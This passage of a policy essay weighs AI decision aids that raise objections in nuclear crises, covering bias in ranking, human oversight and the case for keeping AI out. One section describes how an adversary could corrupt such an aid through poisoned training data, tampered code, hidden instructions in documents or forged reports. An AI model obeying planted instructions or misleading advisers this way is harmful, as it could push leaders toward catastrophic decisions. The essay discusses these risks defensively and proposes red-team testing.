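One remedy is to limit the aid to one or two objections, preferably in place of other text in the briefing, but its value depends on how well the aid ranks them. Suppose the aid finds ten objections, only one of which would change the decision, and the advisers have time to investigate two. If they saw all ten and picked two at random, they would have a 20 per cent chance of investigating the important one. Showing them only the aid's top two would be better if those included the important one more than 20 per cent of the time. Advisers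 would probably pick better than at random, so the aid's top two would have to include it more often than the advisers' own picks would.

No experiment has compared a short list of objections with a long one in a crisis, and the researchers in the hiring experiment didn't vary the limits on their software's messages.

### Whoever picks the objections can steer the decision

Limiting the number of objections gives more power to whoever ranks them, and a one-sided list amounts to a recommendation. Holmes and Wheeler mostly hope for restraint. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, warns that AI decision support may instead push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

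The aid's bias could come from the agency that builds it. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to develop the most capable systems, and those systems would reflect their developers' assumptions. If the Pentagon owned the aid, the State Department might find that the aid seldom questioned military plans, or seldom did so on diplomatic grounds.

No list of options is neutral, even one that a human adviser writes. In the survey about a war with Iran, adding a smaller nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the option of one that would kill 2 million raised overall support for nuclear use. But Slovic and Lin report that support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent when people saw both.

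A designer could respond with symmetrical challenge, in which the aid searches equally hard for faults in every option, including waiting. The aid should also show how strong the evidence for each objection is, because the hypotheses aren't all equally likely. If advisers see a 3 per cent chance that an adversary is planning a first strike and think it is more likely acting out of fear, a screen that gave both explanations equal weight would mislead them.

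A developer could test an aid for bias using pairs of invented crises that contain the same evidence but differ in whether the leader wants to strike or wait. If the adversary was preparing to attack in half of 50 pairs, but independent judges found the objections to striking stronger in 45 of them, the aid would be heavily biased towards restraint. The State Department and the Pentagon could also each choose one objection, so that neither controlled the whole list.

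The evidence for balanced objections is indirect. The house-price experiment compared showing people evidence on every answer with giving them a recommendation, but nobody has compared balanced and one-sided objections to a military plan.

### An adversary who reaches the tool

An adversary planning a surprise attack would only need to make a challenge aid keep suggesting an innocent explanation, without recommending anything. The Federation of American Scientists lists several ways to corrupt an AI system, including poisoning its training data, tampering with its code, and hiding instructions in a document for the model to follow. Large models are hard to inspect, so the corruption might go unnoticed. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) adds that a more capable AI might make fewer routine errors but mislead people more convincingly.

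The adversary could also feed the software false reports instead of tampering with it. In the border war, the quiet offer of talks was reassuring because an adversary planning a first strike had only a 20 per cent chance of making one. Suppose an attacker who would not otherwise offer talks would fake an offer half the time. The chance of seeing an offer before a first strike would rise to 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). For the more suspicious advisers, the same four reports would then imply a 49 per cent chance of a first strike instead of 24 per cent.

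An aid that displayed only "the adversary has offered talks" would hide the problem. If it showed that the offer came through a single intermediary, the advisers could ask who controlled that person. Showing sources also helps guard against honest mistakes. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

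CNN relied on four anonymous sources and didn't explain how officials found the error. But someone evidently checked the claim's source, which is much easier when the source is cited.

In one experiment, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, which gives this design some support. But the experiment didn't test sources planted by an enemy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes simulated attacks on an AI system and its human operators together. In such a test, the testers could slip a forged cable into an exercise and record how many advisers questioned it.

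### Going through the motions

A leader who reads two objections and dismisses them may feel more careful without having thought any harder. Calabria fears that AI will make leaders overconfident during a crisis, for instance by leading them to overestimate how much of an enemy's forces a first strike could destroy. A challenge aid that found only small faults in a first-strike plan would add to that confidence.

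In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) retell a story from Herodotus that fits this objection well. King Croesus consulted the oracles before attacking Persia, and they told him he would destroy a great empire. He attacked without asking which empire they meant, and destroyed his own.

One way to keep leaders from ignoring the challenge is to name an official who must answer each objection. Nobody had to answer the Israeli officer's notes in 2023. Each answer should include a fact that others can check, such as "None of the twelve targets is a communications site, and the list is attached," rather than just an assurance like "We have considered the risk to command links."

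The aid could then keep a record of the replies. A reviewer could see whether the officials had engaged with the objections and whether their answers held up. If no objection changed a plan in fifty exercises, the aid probably serves no purpose. As with premortems, a written record could make people less frank. One compromise is to record the officials' answers but not the discussion that led to them.

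The case for both the named official and the record rests on reasoning alone. In an experiment, researchers could give teams the same flawed plan and the same objection, require only half the teams to answer the objection in writing, and count how many in each half found the flaw.

### Leaving it to people

The broadest objection is that AI has no place in nuclear deliberation. In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned at a Vatican meeting that AI was rapidly eroding human control over nuclear decisions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives a more technical reason. Nuclear crises are rare and depend on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved, so they leave little data to learn from, and a system trained on other crises may misread the signals.

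Human advisers, by contrast, may have met the adversary's leaders, and a president can question these advisers and hold them responsible. But relying on machines could weaken their abilities. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* warns that regular use of generative AI may erode the thinking skills that national security staff need. Advisers who had let a program find objections for years might be poor at finding them when the program failed.

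The shortage of data on nuclear crises is a stronger objection to using AI to predict what an adversary will do than to using it to point out that nobody has photographed the warhead store since noon. Human advisers have little experience of such crises either, and the record of official dissenters is mixed. Militaries already use AI for intelligence and targeting. A ban that covered only challenge aids would leave leaders with AI that produces targets but none that questions those targets. Many supporters of a ban would want to remove both.

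*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) doubts that countries could agree on limits, because even very intrusive inspections might not verify compliance. It instead offers six signs that a use of AI is lower-risk. The table applies these signs to a challenge aid in two positions.

| Sign of lower risk | Analysts use it days before a decision | A president uses it after a missile warning |
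|---|---|---|
| The stakes are minimal | No, but other people review the work | No |
| Companies are developing similar tools | Yes | Only in part |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Hardly any |
| There are clear criteria for judging it | Few, because the adversary's motive may stay unknown | Some, for facts such as which sensors have reported |
| Users can isolate it if it fails | Yes | Only if it is separate from the warning system |
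| There are ways to limit the harm | Yes, analysts can discard a bad objection | Few |

The analysts' aid looks much safer, provided it is used only for its intended task. Probasco and colleagues recommend military decision aids with a narrow, well-tested purpose, and give IARPA's REASON as an example of a narrow one. They worry about all-purpose assistants that identify units, analyse intelligence and suggest actions through one chat window, because users will give them tasks that nobody has tested. A challenge aid built on a general language model would have this problem. If an adviser typed "So what should we do?", it could start recommending actions. Its designers would have to block recommendations or leave out the chat window.

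People could also keep the job of challenging the president and use the aid only as a check. Vanderbilt University's *Breaking the Cycle of Strategic Failure* (2025) calls for independent red teams with "direct access to leadership". Such a team could write its own objections first, consult the aid for anything it had missed, and put forward only the objections it was willing to defend. The president would hear each objection from a person who could answer questions about it. In the experiment with meals, people relied less on a machine's mistakes when they had to commit to an answer first, though nobody has shown that this preserves their skills over years.

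The case for keeping AI out is much stronger in the minutes after a missile warning. The red team could write the two or three most important questions in advance, without AI, and print them on a card for the president.
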